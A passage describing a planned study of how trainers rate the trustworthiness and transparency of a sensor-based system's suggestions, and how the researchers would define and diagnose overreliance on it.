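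Before learning whether each suggestion was right, trainers would rate how likely it was to be right, how much they trusted the system and how well they understood why it had made the suggestion. They would also say whether anything seemed wrong. The researchers could compare transparency ratings for right suggestions, errors that trainers noticed and errors that they missed. If ratings fell only for the errors they noticed, mistakes would make the system seem less transparent only to people who caught them. Answering so many questions might make trainers unusually attentive, so the researchers would leave the questions out of some sessions.

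Trainers would be relying too much on the system if they accepted its suggestions more readily than they should, given how well they can tell right suggestions from wrong ones, how often the system is actually wrong, and the agreed seriousness of each kind of mistake. If they accepted suggestions about as readily as they should, but wrong ones still led them to worse decisions than they made unaided, telling them to be more suspicious would not help. They would need a better way to see when the sensor was wrong.
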